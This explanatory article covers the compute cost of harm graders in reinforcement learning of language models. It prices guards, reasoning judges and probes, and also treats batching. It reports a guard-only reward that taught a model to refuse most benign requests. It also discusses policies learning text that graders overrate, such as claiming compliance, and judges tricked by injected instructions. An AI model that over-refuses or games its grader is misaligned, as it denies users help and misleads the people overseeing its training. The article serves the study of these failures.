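# The compute cost of harm grading in online reinforcement learning, and cascades of cheap and expensive graders

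## How harm is scored while a language model is being trained

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training to improve mathematics and coding, and to make a model less willing to help with fraud or weapons. A short program can often check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but no such program exists for harm, so in practice another language model reads and grades each response.

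The computing time needed to grade a response for harm depends on the grader. A small classifier scores a response almost instantly. A large model that writes out its reasoning first is usually better on hard cases but uses far more compute per call. Some designs combine the two in a cascade, where the classifier scores every response and the large model grades only selected ones.

### One training step

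The model being trained is the *policy*, and a response sampled from it is a *rollout*. When the model works as an agent, a rollout is the whole trajectory of actions and tool results. In *online* reinforcement learning, the rollouts come from the current policy. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a repeated loop of generating, evaluating and updating.

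The training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes several responses to each. The responses to one prompt form a *group*. The grader scores every response. The program compares each score with the others in its group, adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring responses more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely, and copies the new weights to the machines that generate text. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used 32 questions per step and 16 responses to each, which makes 512 responses to score before each weight update.

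The result of the comparison is the rollout's *advantage*. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used, a rollout with score rᵢ has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose the grader gives 1 to a safe response and 0 to a harmful one, and six of eight rollouts are safe. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each safe rollout gets +0.58 and each harmful one gets −1.73. If the grader mistakes one of the two harmful responses for a safe one, that response gets +0.38, the same as the safe ones. The update then makes the harmful response more likely, which is worse than losing the data point.

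If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing, although the policy has written all eight responses and the grader has read them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, work out how often this happens with a safe-or-unsafe score. When the policy answers a prompt safely with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains both kinds with probability

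1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

If each response has probability p of being graded safe, a group of eight rollouts has a 99% chance of containing both safe and unsafe responses at p = 0.5, but only about an 8% chance at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. The low end is more worrying because GRPO gives every response in a group of eight failures zero advantage, just as it does with eight successes. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts, half of the eight-response groups were entirely unsafe. Finer scores avoid the exact zero, but dividing by the standard deviation can make a trivial difference, such as 0.98 versus 0.99, count as much as a large one.

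### Why the grades have to be fresh

In supervised training, an annotator labels an example once, and the label stays valid on every later pass because the text never changes. In online reinforcement learning, the policy writes different responses to the same prompts after each update, and these need new grades. The number of grading calls therefore grows with the number of steps, and no one can collect the grades in advance. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) sampled 8 responses to each of 32 prompts per step for 300 steps, a total of 76,800 rollouts for one modest run on a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

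Online reinforcement learning does not always train on responses from the current policy. DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches, so the later updates in each round used responses from a slightly older policy. This changes when the grades are needed, but every new response must still be graded.

The other way to reduce grading is to train offline. In *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a frozen copy of the model writes its responses once, with an added instruction to refuse when the prompt is harmful. A guard model grades each response once and discards those it labels unsafe, and the model is then trained on the fixed set that remains, using ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen3-0.6B, this gave better safety than GRPO, with comparable reasoning, in about one-seventh of the time. Qwen3-0.6B is very small, so the result may not carry over to large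 models. Still, it is a reason to ask whether a run has to be online before planning the compute for its grading.

### The graders

A *guard model* is a small language model, mostly of 1 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. It reads the prompt and the response and writes a few tokens (words or pieces of words). The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models in three sizes, 0.6B, 4B and 8B, with a third label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable rules differ. Their output also gives the type of harm and whether the response is a refusal. A training run can use the label as a score of 0 or 1, or it can use the probability the model assigns to the label. Lee, Moon and colleagues, for example, set the score at 1 minus the probability of harm.

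A *scalar reward model* outputs a number instead of a written verdict, using a final layer that computes the number from the model's internal representation of the text. DeepSeek-AI trained one for safety on 106,000 prompts, with responses that annotators or models had labeled safe or unsafe under fixed guidelines. Chen and colleagues used an 8B model that scores safety, utility and honesty separately.

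A *judge* is a large general model that receives written safety rules or a rubric in its prompt and usually reasons before it answers. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), Qwen3-32B grades eight rollouts per prompt on a five-point scale, and on safety prompts the grade also covers helpfulness. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI grade each response against a written specification for its category of harm. Full compliance scores 1, a severe violation scores 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. Grading against written rules lets a developer change the rules without training a new grader.

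The judge uses more compute than a guard model, but it is not more accurate on every test set. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) compared many graders by F1, which accounts for both missed harm and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect grader. On the WildGuardMix test set, the guard Llama Guard 3 (8B) scored 0.950 and the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 0.935. On BeaverTails, the reasoning model led by 0.931 to 0.839. Its lead was wider on DynaBench, where the cases come with custom rules, at 0.576 to 0.131. But an ordinary 8B instruction-following model scored 0.734 there, so much of that gap seems to come from whether the grader follows the rules it is given, and little from size or reasoning.

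The Qwen Team has trained a model using a guard's label, without its probabilities, as a reward, although the results were in one respect too strong. Jiang and colleagues go too far in arguing that neither guards nor reasoning judges can serve as rewards inside the training loop. Their reasoning is that a guard's probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, while a judge's are too flat to guide learning. Their own scalar model gave the best combined safety and helpfulness in all five online training comparisons, but they compared it with a guard and a prompted 8B model, not with a reasoning judge.

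### Counting a grader's mistakes

Three rates describe how a grader performs on a batch. The *harm rate* is the share of the policy's rollouts that are truly harmful. *Sensitivity* is the share of the harmful rollouts that the grader flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of the harmless ones that it flags. Here are invented counts for a step with 1,024 rollouts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
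|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 56 | 8 | 64 |
| Harmless | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 104 | 920 | 1,024 |

Of the 1,024 responses, 64 are harmful, a harm rate of 6.25%. The grader catches 56 of these, a sensitivity of 87.5%, and wrongly flags 48 of the 960 harmless responses, a false-positive rate of 5%. Despite that low rate, only 56 of its 104 flags are correct. If training works and the number of harmful responses falls to 16 in 1,024, the same grader will catch 14 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so nearly four in five flags will be wrong.

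A false alarm also distorts the update for the whole group. A group of eight harmless rollouts should produce no update, but a single false alarm gives the flagged rollout an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38 each. With a 5% false-positive rate and independent errors, about a third of all-harmless groups will contain at least one false alarm.

Determining which responses are truly harmful requires a reference, usually human labels. Lee, Moon and colleagues had these for 267 harmful responses in the WildGuardTest benchmark. Their grader, a commercial classifier called Jev, passed 30 of them as safe with a confidence of at least 0.93. Its sensitivity on that set therefore cannot exceed 237 in 267, or 89%, however well it handles the cases it is unsure about. At that level of confidence, it flagged no safe responses as harmful. The policy's own responses may be easier or harder to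 grade than the benchmark's, so the team also had two other models score the rollouts during training and used those scores only for measurement, not in the reward.

### Training Qwen3-4B on a guard's verdicts

The Qwen Team tested its 4B guard as the *harm reward*, the part of the training score that measures how harmful a rollout is. The policy was Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or think first. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests, some stated plainly and some disguised.

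Before training, the team had Qwen3-4B write eight responses to each prompt and threw out every prompt whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, because, by the mixed-group formula, such prompts would mostly have produced groups with no signal. That left 13,700 samples for the thinking mode and 6,700 for the direct mode. The filter reflects the policy at the start of training, so a prompt that gives mixed groups then can later produce only safe responses as training succeeds.

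The algorithm was Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). As *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) explains, it keeps GRPO's groups and advantages but works on whole responses where GRPO works token by token. The team tried two rewards. The guard-only reward was

- r = 1 if the guard labels both the thinking and the final answer "safe"
- r = 0 otherwise, with "controversial" counting as not safe

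The hybrid reward brought in WorldPM-Helpsteer2, a separate model that scores helpfulness. With w for its score,

- r = min(−10, w) if the thinking or the answer is unsafe
- r = min(−5, w) if the answer is a refusal
- r = w otherwise

An unsafe response can thus never score above −10, however helpful it is, and a refusal can never score above −5.

The team evaluated the policy on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. They did not use Qwen3Guard to measure safety, because the policy had just been trained on that grader's scores. Instead, they used Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, as the main judge, and WildGuard, a 7B guard model from other developers, as a second check on safety and to count refusals.

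| Mode | Reward | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None (original model) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Direct | Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Direct | Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| Thinking | None (original model) | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| Thinking | Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| Thinking | Hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

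The guard-only policy is almost perfectly safe because it refuses almost everything. Its reward doesn't favour answers over refusals, and refusing is the surest way to score 1. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers all 2,210 test prompts, the policy must have refused at least about 135 of the 210 benign requests, even if it refused every harmful one.

The hybrid reward ranks the responses in each group. When a group contains only harmful responses and refusals, the refusals rank higher and the policy learns to refuse. When the group also contains a safe and useful answer, that answer ranks above the refusals. After training, the policy refuses less often than the original model, and its safety rate, as scored by the judge, rises from 47.5% to 86.5% in direct mode.

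The hybrid policy's measured safety depends on the grader. In direct mode, WildGuard flags 1.9% of its responses and Qwen3-235B flags 13.5%. Qwen3-235B may apply stricter rules, or WildGuard, a smaller model, may miss harm that Qwen3-235B detects. It is impossible to tell which without human labels. The second explanation would be important for training because the reward also came from a small guard.

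As a side effect, the win rate in thinking mode on Arena-Hard-v2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 13.7% to 11.7% with the guard-only reward and rose to 16.6% with the hybrid. The thinking-mode score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 55.9% to 53.1% with the guard-only reward and to 51.2% with the hybrid, although the Qwen Team reports that the guard-only reward had no noticeable effect on objective benchmarks.

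Other teams have balanced safety and helpfulness differently. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, also took their reward from Qwen3Guard, but withheld the point from refusals only when the prompt was benign. Yuan and colleagues multiplied the safety score by a helpfulness score, and a refusal that offered constructive alternatives could count as helpful. Each of these rewards depends on more than a harm verdict, so harm grading accounts for only part of the compute used for scoring.

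### A run to price

The worked examples from here on use the same hypothetical training run. Each step takes 128 prompts and samples 8 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 1,024 rollouts, each graded in its own call. Every call contains 1,000 tokens of safety rules, the 300-token prompt and the 700-token response. The grader therefore processes 2,000 tokens per call and 2,048,000 per step, half of which are the same safety rules repeated in every call.

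The example's batch of 1,024 rollouts is twice the size of DeepSeek-AI's and four times that of Lee, Moon and colleagues. Over 300 steps, it would need 307,200 grader calls. The example assumes one call per rollout, on only the final response, which is also what Yuan and colleagues grade. A team that also grades the policy's thinking, as the Qwen Team did, has to add those tokens, which can easily outnumber the answer's tokens for a reasoning model.

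## What one grading call costs

For every token that a language model processes, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A grading call therefore needs roughly

2 × active parameters × (input tokens + output tokens)

arithmetic operations. The *active* parameters are the ones that run for a given token. In an ordinary model, that means all of them. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks and sends each token through only a few. The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention adds a few percent at 2,000 or 3,000 tokens and considerably more for a long agent trajectory.

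Each call in the example run has 2,000 input tokens. A 1B guard that answers with one token needs 2 × 1 billion × 2,001 operations, which is about 4 trillion (4 TFLOP). Suppose a judge has 37 billion active parameters, as DeepSeek-R1 does, and writes 1,000 tokens. It needs 2 × 37 billion × 3,000 operations, or 222 TFLOP.

| Grader | Active parameters | Tokens written | TFLOP per call | TFLOP per step (1,024 calls) |
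|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B guard | 1 billion | 1 | 4 | 4,100 |
| 8B guard | 8 billion | 1 | 32 | 32,800 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 5.1 billion | 1,000 | 31 | 31,300 |
| Large judge | 37 billion | 1,000 | 222 | 227,300 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b is an open-weight judge that reasons from whatever safety rules the developer supplies. It has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, according to Microsoft's model catalogue page *gpt oss safeguard 20b*. It can write 1,000 tokens of reasoning with slightly fewer operations than an 8B guard uses for a one-token verdict, but it needs memory for all 117 billion parameters.

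That comparison understates how much compute reasoning takes. An 8B policy needs about 16 TFLOP to read its 300-token prompt and write a 700-token response. The 8B guard needs twice as many operations to grade that response, because it also reads the safety rules, but it finishes far sooner.

### Reading is fast and writing is slow

A model reads its input in a parallel pass called *prefill*. All 2,000 tokens are available from the start, so the chip can load a weight from memory and apply it to many tokens at once. The model writes its output one token at a time, in a process called *decode*, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to load the active weights again and does very little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can load data, limits how fast the model can write.

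An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second and load roughly 3 trillion bytes per second. Suppose it reaches half its peak speed in prefill. At two bytes per weight, the 8B guard takes up 16 GB.

- Reading 2,000 tokens takes 32 trillion operations, or 64 milliseconds.
- Writing one further token takes 16 billion operations, or 0.016 milliseconds of arithmetic at peak speed, but loading the 16 GB of weights takes 5.3 milliseconds.

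During decoding, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The policy would need about 3.7 seconds to write its 700 tokens on this chip, while the guard would need 64 milliseconds to grade them.

Prefill produces the first output token, so a guard with a one-token verdict skips decoding. If the guard also names the type of harm and writes 15 tokens in all, the other 14 add 75 milliseconds and more than double the call's duration.

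If the large judge decodes 50 tokens per second, its 1,000 output tokens take 20 seconds. Reading the input takes under a tenth of a second if eight such chips share the work. Reading therefore takes less than 1% of the call's time, even though it accounts for two-thirds of the judge's operations under the formula. The judge uses 7 times as many operations as the 8B guard but takes about 300 times as long to return a verdict. Batching lets many calls share each load of weights, so each call's share of hardware time is much less than the 20 seconds the caller waits.

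Commercial judges can be even slower. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that always reasons before it answers, takes 108 seconds to produce its first token. Its reasoning effort is adjustable, and a short grading task may need less reasoning.

### Prices in late 2026

A developer who buys grading from a provider pays per token, with a higher rate for output. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists the smaller of OpenAI's two open safety judges at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives $8 and $40 for a frontier model. OpenAI sells its GPT-6 models at three levels, from Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 to Astra at $10 and $50. With 2,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, the example run would cost:

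| Judge | One call | One step | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | $0.00045 | $0.46 | $138 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0007 | $0.72 | $215 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.014 | $14 | $4,300 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.056 | $57 | $17,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.070 | $72 | $21,500 |

These are list prices, with no discount for the safety rules repeated in every call. For comparison, the 8B guard would need about five and a half hours on the chip assumed above, which would cost $16 at a rental price of $3 an hour. The 1B guard would cost about $2.

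The 1,000 output tokens are the least certain figure in this estimate. On the day that OpenRouter shows, its customers' calls to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b used 308 million prompt tokens and produced 35.9 million reasoning tokens, or about 12 reasoning tokens per 100 prompt tokens. At that ratio, the judge in the example would produce about 230 reasoning tokens, and the call would cost about half as much. Those customers may have easier cases or may have set the reasoning effort low, and a frontier judge at high effort could produce several thousand tokens. Output makes up over two-thirds of the Fable 5.2 bill even at 1,000 tokens, so the judge's output is worth measuring on a few hundred real rollouts before budgeting a run.

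A frontier judge has another drawback for harm grading. Anthropic routes many queries that trigger its biology and cybersecurity safeguards to less capable models, though API customers have to configure this fallback themselves. A grading prompt that contains a dangerous biology answer seems likely to trigger the safeguards, so a weaker model could end up grading the rollouts that most need a strong judge.

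These prices will date quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price per token for a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the score. It also cites a narrower measure, the expected cost of one correct answer, which fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on the mathematics test MATH 500 but only 3.23 on the harder AIME 2024. None of these figures is for harm grading, and they vary too much to plan with. A developer also gets the full savings only by keeping the quality of the judge fixed. One who always buys the newest frontier model saves much less. Fable 5.2, for example, costs 20% less than Fable 5.1 did.

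### Three ways to read out a verdict

Since writing is the slow part, a grader is cheaper when it writes less. There are three common ways to get a verdict out of a model:

- **Written answer.** The model writes its verdict, with or without reasoning first, and a program extracts it from the text. Sometimes the text doesn't follow the expected format and the program finds nothing.
- **Token probability.** The program asks a yes-or-no question and reads the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next token. The score is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). This takes one prefill and no decode.
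- **Linear probe.** The program takes the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that the model computes internally for a token, and calculates σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Someone has to fit w and b to labeled examples, but the model itself stays unchanged. A probe also needs only a prefill.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B. The judges graded answers to science questions, not harm. Each question had a rubric of 6 to 11 criteria, and the judge decided separately whether the answer satisfied each one. GPT-4o's decisions served as the correct labels. The middle columns below give macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "satisfied" and "not satisfied". The last column gives the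 score of a policy trained with that size of probe as its reward.

| Judge model | Written answer | Token probability | Probe | Policy trained on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.506 |

A probe on the smallest model matched GPT-4o's labels more closely than the largest model's written answers did. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because only the probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels, and Xie and colleagues also tuned its cut-off between yes and no. When they fine-tuned the 1.7B model to write verdicts, its macro-F1 rose from 0.443 to 0.708. On their other test set, where every rubric had the same simple format, the fine-tuned 1.7B model had a weighted accuracy of 0.902, compared with 0.875 for the probe.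 Guard models have already been fine-tuned in this way, so replacing a guard model's written label with a probe would probably bring a smaller gain than the one in the table.

For the training test, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science prompts. Each step used 8 prompts with 4 rollouts each, and only the judge differed between runs. After 800 steps, GPT-4o scored each policy on 100 held-out prompts. The untrained model scored 0.232. The policy trained on the 1.7B probe scored 0.643 (95% interval 0.573 to 0.708), and the one trained on written verdicts from the 8B model scored 0.594 (0.523 to 0.662). The probe's lead may be chance, because the intervals overlap heavily and all the runs used the same random seed, but using the probe did not visibly harm training.

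The probe also used much less judge time, 2.33 hours against 24.98 for the written-verdict judge, a ratio of 10.7. The judge's 8B model has 4.7 times as many parameters as the probe's model, which leaves a factor of about 2.3 for the difference in how the verdict is read out. That factor is small because the 8B judge wrote only a 0 or a 1 in a fixed format; a judge that reasoned first would have taken far longer. The whole run took only 1.26 times as long with written verdicts, because judge calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training step took the same time either way.

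The last column of the table shows the risk of choosing a reward by its accuracy on a fixed test set. The 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o but produced the worst policy of the four. Xie and colleagues found that in eight groups of rollouts from the end of that run, the probe had given nearly every response a 1, which left GRPO almost nothing to learn from.

Fitting the probe for the training run took 500 responses labeled by GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43. But a probe fitted to one model's responses may do worse on another's. On responses from two other model families, the macro-F1 of the 1.7B probe dropped from 0.835 to 0.741. A policy's responses also change during training, so a probe may need fresh labels during a long run. Xie and colleagues expect that safety-critical uses may need additional calibration.

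### Probing the policy itself

The probe in that study sat on a separate model, which had to read every response. A probe on the policy can skip even this, because the policy has already computed its hidden states while writing. Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, built such a reward for agents that work in several steps. It scores whether each step is correct, again not whether it is harmful. With a 7B policy on an Nvidia A6000, they measured the time to score one step:

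- about 0.2 milliseconds for PAIR
- 30 to 50 milliseconds for methods that run the policy once more over the known correct answer
- about 500 milliseconds for a call to GPT-4o-mini as judge

Kim and colleagues calculate that a run with 770,000 scored steps would need about 2.5 minutes of PAIR and 107 hours of judge calls. The 107 hours assume one call after another. A real run would send many at once, so the figure is a better measure of total work than of waiting time.

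Policies trained with PAIR solved 24.9% of the tasks in GTA, a set of tool-use problems, compared with 23.9% for those trained with the GPT-4o-mini judge. On the larger ToolBench, they solved 45.0% and 42.0%, respectively. The GTA difference is well within the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint of each run, which overstates the performance of any method whose results fluctuate during training.

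The PAIR paper reports that an ordinary hidden-state probe did well when all earlier steps were correct. When an earlier step contained an error, the probe tended to score steps that fitted the error higher than steps that repaired it. On a test made up only of such cases, it did no better than chance. PAIR therefore adds a second small model that uses attention, meaning which parts of the text the policy draws on at each step. A harm probe might make a similar mistake on an agent trajectory that has already gone wrong, rating a harmful step as normal because it follows naturally from the previous ones. Nobody has shown this for harm, but a developer could test for it with edited trajectories.

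Rewarding a model according to its own hidden states is also risky. Every weight update changes those states, and the policy can come to produce states that score well without behaving any better. Kim and colleagues had to use a very low learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. At higher rates, the reward saturated within 100 steps and success on the tasks fell sharply. A probe on a separate, frozen model requires one prefill per response and avoids part of this problem, because the policy can't directly alter the hidden states the probe uses. The policy can still learn to write text that the probe scores too favorably.

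Anthropic has tested the same saving on actual harm, though for monitoring a finished model rather than training one. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate classifier to screen for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the model. They trained cheaper detectors on some 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons. The test set included 2,500 prompts that human testers had used to get a harmful response from a model. They measured how many harmful prompts each detector caught at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

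The best low-compute detector retrained a copy of the main model's last layer and reused the main model's computation for all the layers below it. It slightly outperformed a separate classifier that used a quarter as much compute as the main model. Cunningham and colleagues give 4.25% as an illustrative figure for the detector's extra compute, because the real figure depends on architectural details that Anthropic keeps secret.

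A linear probe used about 0.1% of the main model's compute, by the same illustrative estimate, and performed between separate classifiers that used 2% and 9%. Its performance depended heavily on how it combined the tokens. A probe that averages over the whole text can miss a short dangerous passage, because 20 harmful tokens in a 700-token response make up less than 3% of the average. Such a probe did worse than the smallest classifier tested, which used 0.6% of the main model's compute. The successful version scored every token, kept a running average in which the newest token counted for half, and took the highest value of that average.

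The low-compute detectors also worked as filters. When they passed only suspicious prompts to a classifier as large as the main model, total compute fell more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance.

These detectors classified only prompts, while a harm reward has to grade responses. The human testers were also attacking other models and did not know about the new detectors. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could be relatively weaker under direct attack. Reinforcement learning comes close to a direct attack because it favours whatever text the grader scores highly. Their results therefore support using probes as monitors more than using them as the only reward.

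### What a smaller grader gives up

The accuracy lost by using a smaller model depends on the task, as in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, and is often less than the difference in compute would suggest. In the science study, a probe on a model with one-thirteenth of the parameters lost 0.07 in macro-F1.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests of reasoning judges of different sizes. The first gave the judge several sets of safety rules at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right for every set. The other two used OpenAI's 2022 moderation data and ToxicChat, a set of real queries to a chatbot.

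| Judge | All rules correct | 2022 moderation data, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b (no safety fine-tuning) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (no safety fine-tuning) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| OpenAI's internal safety judge | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

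A score of 46.3% understates the judge's accuracy on each set of rules, which would be about 86% if every input came with five sets and the errors were independent. Moving from the 20b to the 120b judge gains 2.7 points on this test and nothing on the other two. Fine-tuning for the task gains 11 to 14 points at either size. Going by these results, a developer with money for one improvement should look for a judge trained to apply written rules before a bigger one.

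OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be better for complex risks. It also says that gpt-oss-safeguard can take too much time and compute to run on all content. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select the content that its internal version of the model assesses.

In the same report, OpenAI tested whether a user's message could trick the models into writing a phrase that their instructions forbade. The larger judge had a clear advantage, with the 120b model resisting in 72.8% of cases and the 20b model in 51.2%, but both did worse than the models from which OpenAI had made them. The test used the judges as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, and a response under grading is not quite the same as a user's message. Still, the result matters more in training than in ordinary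 moderation, because a policy that happens to write something like "this response complies with all the rules" will keep doing so if the judge rewards it.

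## Batching and caching the calls

The timings so far, 64 milliseconds for the 8B guard and 20 seconds for the large judge, were for a single call. A training step in the example run sends 1,024 calls, and the total time depends on the *inference engine*, the program that loads a model and schedules the calls to it. Two widely used open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, can process many calls together (batching) and reuse earlier results for text that several calls share (caching).

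### Long answers gain most from batching

Batching speeds up writing because one load of the weights can serve every call that is waiting for its next token. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the speed of Qwen3-14B on vLLM at four batch sizes:

| Calls in the batch | Tokens per second, all calls | Tokens per second, each call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 86 |
| 4 | 314 | 79 |
| 16 | 1,248 | 78 |
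| 64 | 4,053 | 63 |

Running 64 calls at a time instead of one raises total output 47-fold and slows each call by about a quarter. At these speeds, a 14B judge that writes 1,000 tokens about each of 1,024 rollouts would need 3.3 hours one call at a time and a little over four minutes in batches of 64. The test used short mathematics problems and answers of at most 128 tokens, so a judge with 2,000 tokens to read would be slower. On a weaker chip, the gain can also start to shrink at smaller batch sizes. *Bench360* (2025) found that on Nvidia's L4, doubling the batch from 16 to 32 calls raised output by only 43% on vLLM and 62% on SGLang.

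Memory limits the size of the batch. The engine keeps a *KV cache*, which stores intermediate results called keys and values for every token in a running call. The attention layers need these results to process later tokens. *PrefillOnly* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cache at about 12 GB per 100,000 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. A judge of that size with 2,000 tokens in and 1,000 out would need 0.36 GB per call. If the weights take up 16 GB of a chip's 80 GB of memory, the chip has room for fewer than 180 calls at once.

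A guard with a one-token verdict gains much less from batching, because a single prefill has enough arithmetic to keep the chip busy. Under the assumptions used earlier, loading the 8B guard's weights takes 5.3 milliseconds, as long as the arithmetic for about 170 tokens. A 2,000-token call spends far longer on arithmetic than on loading weights, so adding a second call to the batch nearly doubles the time. Du and colleagues' engine, which they built on vLLM for one-token answers, therefore runs calls one at a time. Two 64-millisecond calls finish after 64 and 128 milliseconds, whereas in a batch both would finish after 128. This matters more for a live service than for training, where the update usually has to wait for the last grade.

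*How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy, 2026) measured the effect of batching on a small scalar reward model, run with ONNX Runtime on a laptop GPU. The model scored 39.8 responses per second one at a time and 53.7 in batches of eight with similar lengths, a gain of 35%. When the program padded every response in the batch to the same length, throughput fell to 10.0 because the GPU spent most of its time on padding. vLLM and SGLang pack texts of different lengths together without padding, but a team that runs a reward model through its own training code should check whether that code adds padding.

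Batching does help a guard that generates more than one token. In the earlier example, naming the type of harm added 75 milliseconds. If a batch of 32 calls shares that time, it adds about 2 milliseconds per call.

Larger batches also reduce the extra GPU time that reasoning takes per input, for the same reason. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed guards in batches of eight. Llama Guard 3 (8B) took 29 milliseconds per input and generated about 3 tokens, while GuardReasoner-8B, which writes out its reasoning first, took 792 milliseconds and generated 285. Du and colleagues report a much smaller gap for Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, where a call with 2,048 tokens in and 256 out took only 1.5 times as long as one with a single output token. The ratio would be higher for a lone call, because loading the weights another 255 times takes over a second, so the figure presumably describes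 a heavily loaded server. Reasoning added little in the *REALGUARD* test. Qwen3Guard's 8B model answered directly in 64 milliseconds and matched GuardReasoner at spotting harmful responses, with an F1 of 81.3% to GuardReasoner's 81.0%.

Two measurements on vLLM show how fast a grader of this size can run. *Protect* (2025) reports an average of 25.6 milliseconds per text for the 7B guard WildGuard on one H100, with at most two output tokens. At that rate, grading 1,024 texts one after another would take 26 seconds. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) reports that Rubric-RM-8B, a reward model that writes its verdict, made 1,628 judgments of 50 output tokens each in 46.5 seconds. That is 35 judgments per second, or 29 seconds for 1,024. Rubric-RM-8B's prompts averaged about 900 tokens, and WildGuard's were probably short too, because the arithmetic for 2,000 tokens would take longer than 26 milliseconds.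 A minute per step is therefore a safer estimate for the example run, before any caching.

### Waiting for a batch to fill

If a grader starts only when it has a full batch, the rollouts that arrive first have to wait. If rollouts arrive at 20 per second and the batch size is 64, the first rollout waits 3.2 seconds for the last, and the average wait is 1.6 seconds. The final batch may never fill, so the program needs a time limit after which it grades whatever has arrived.

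Engines such as vLLM avoid most of this with *continuous batching*. They add a new call to the running batch as soon as there is room and remove each call when it finishes, so a short verdict doesn't wait for a long one. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods with a 13B model on an Nvidia A100. Hugging Face's standard pipeline handled 2.8 requests per second in fixed batches of eight, and vLLM handled 14.1. Some of that fivefold difference probably comes from vLLM running more than eight requests at once.

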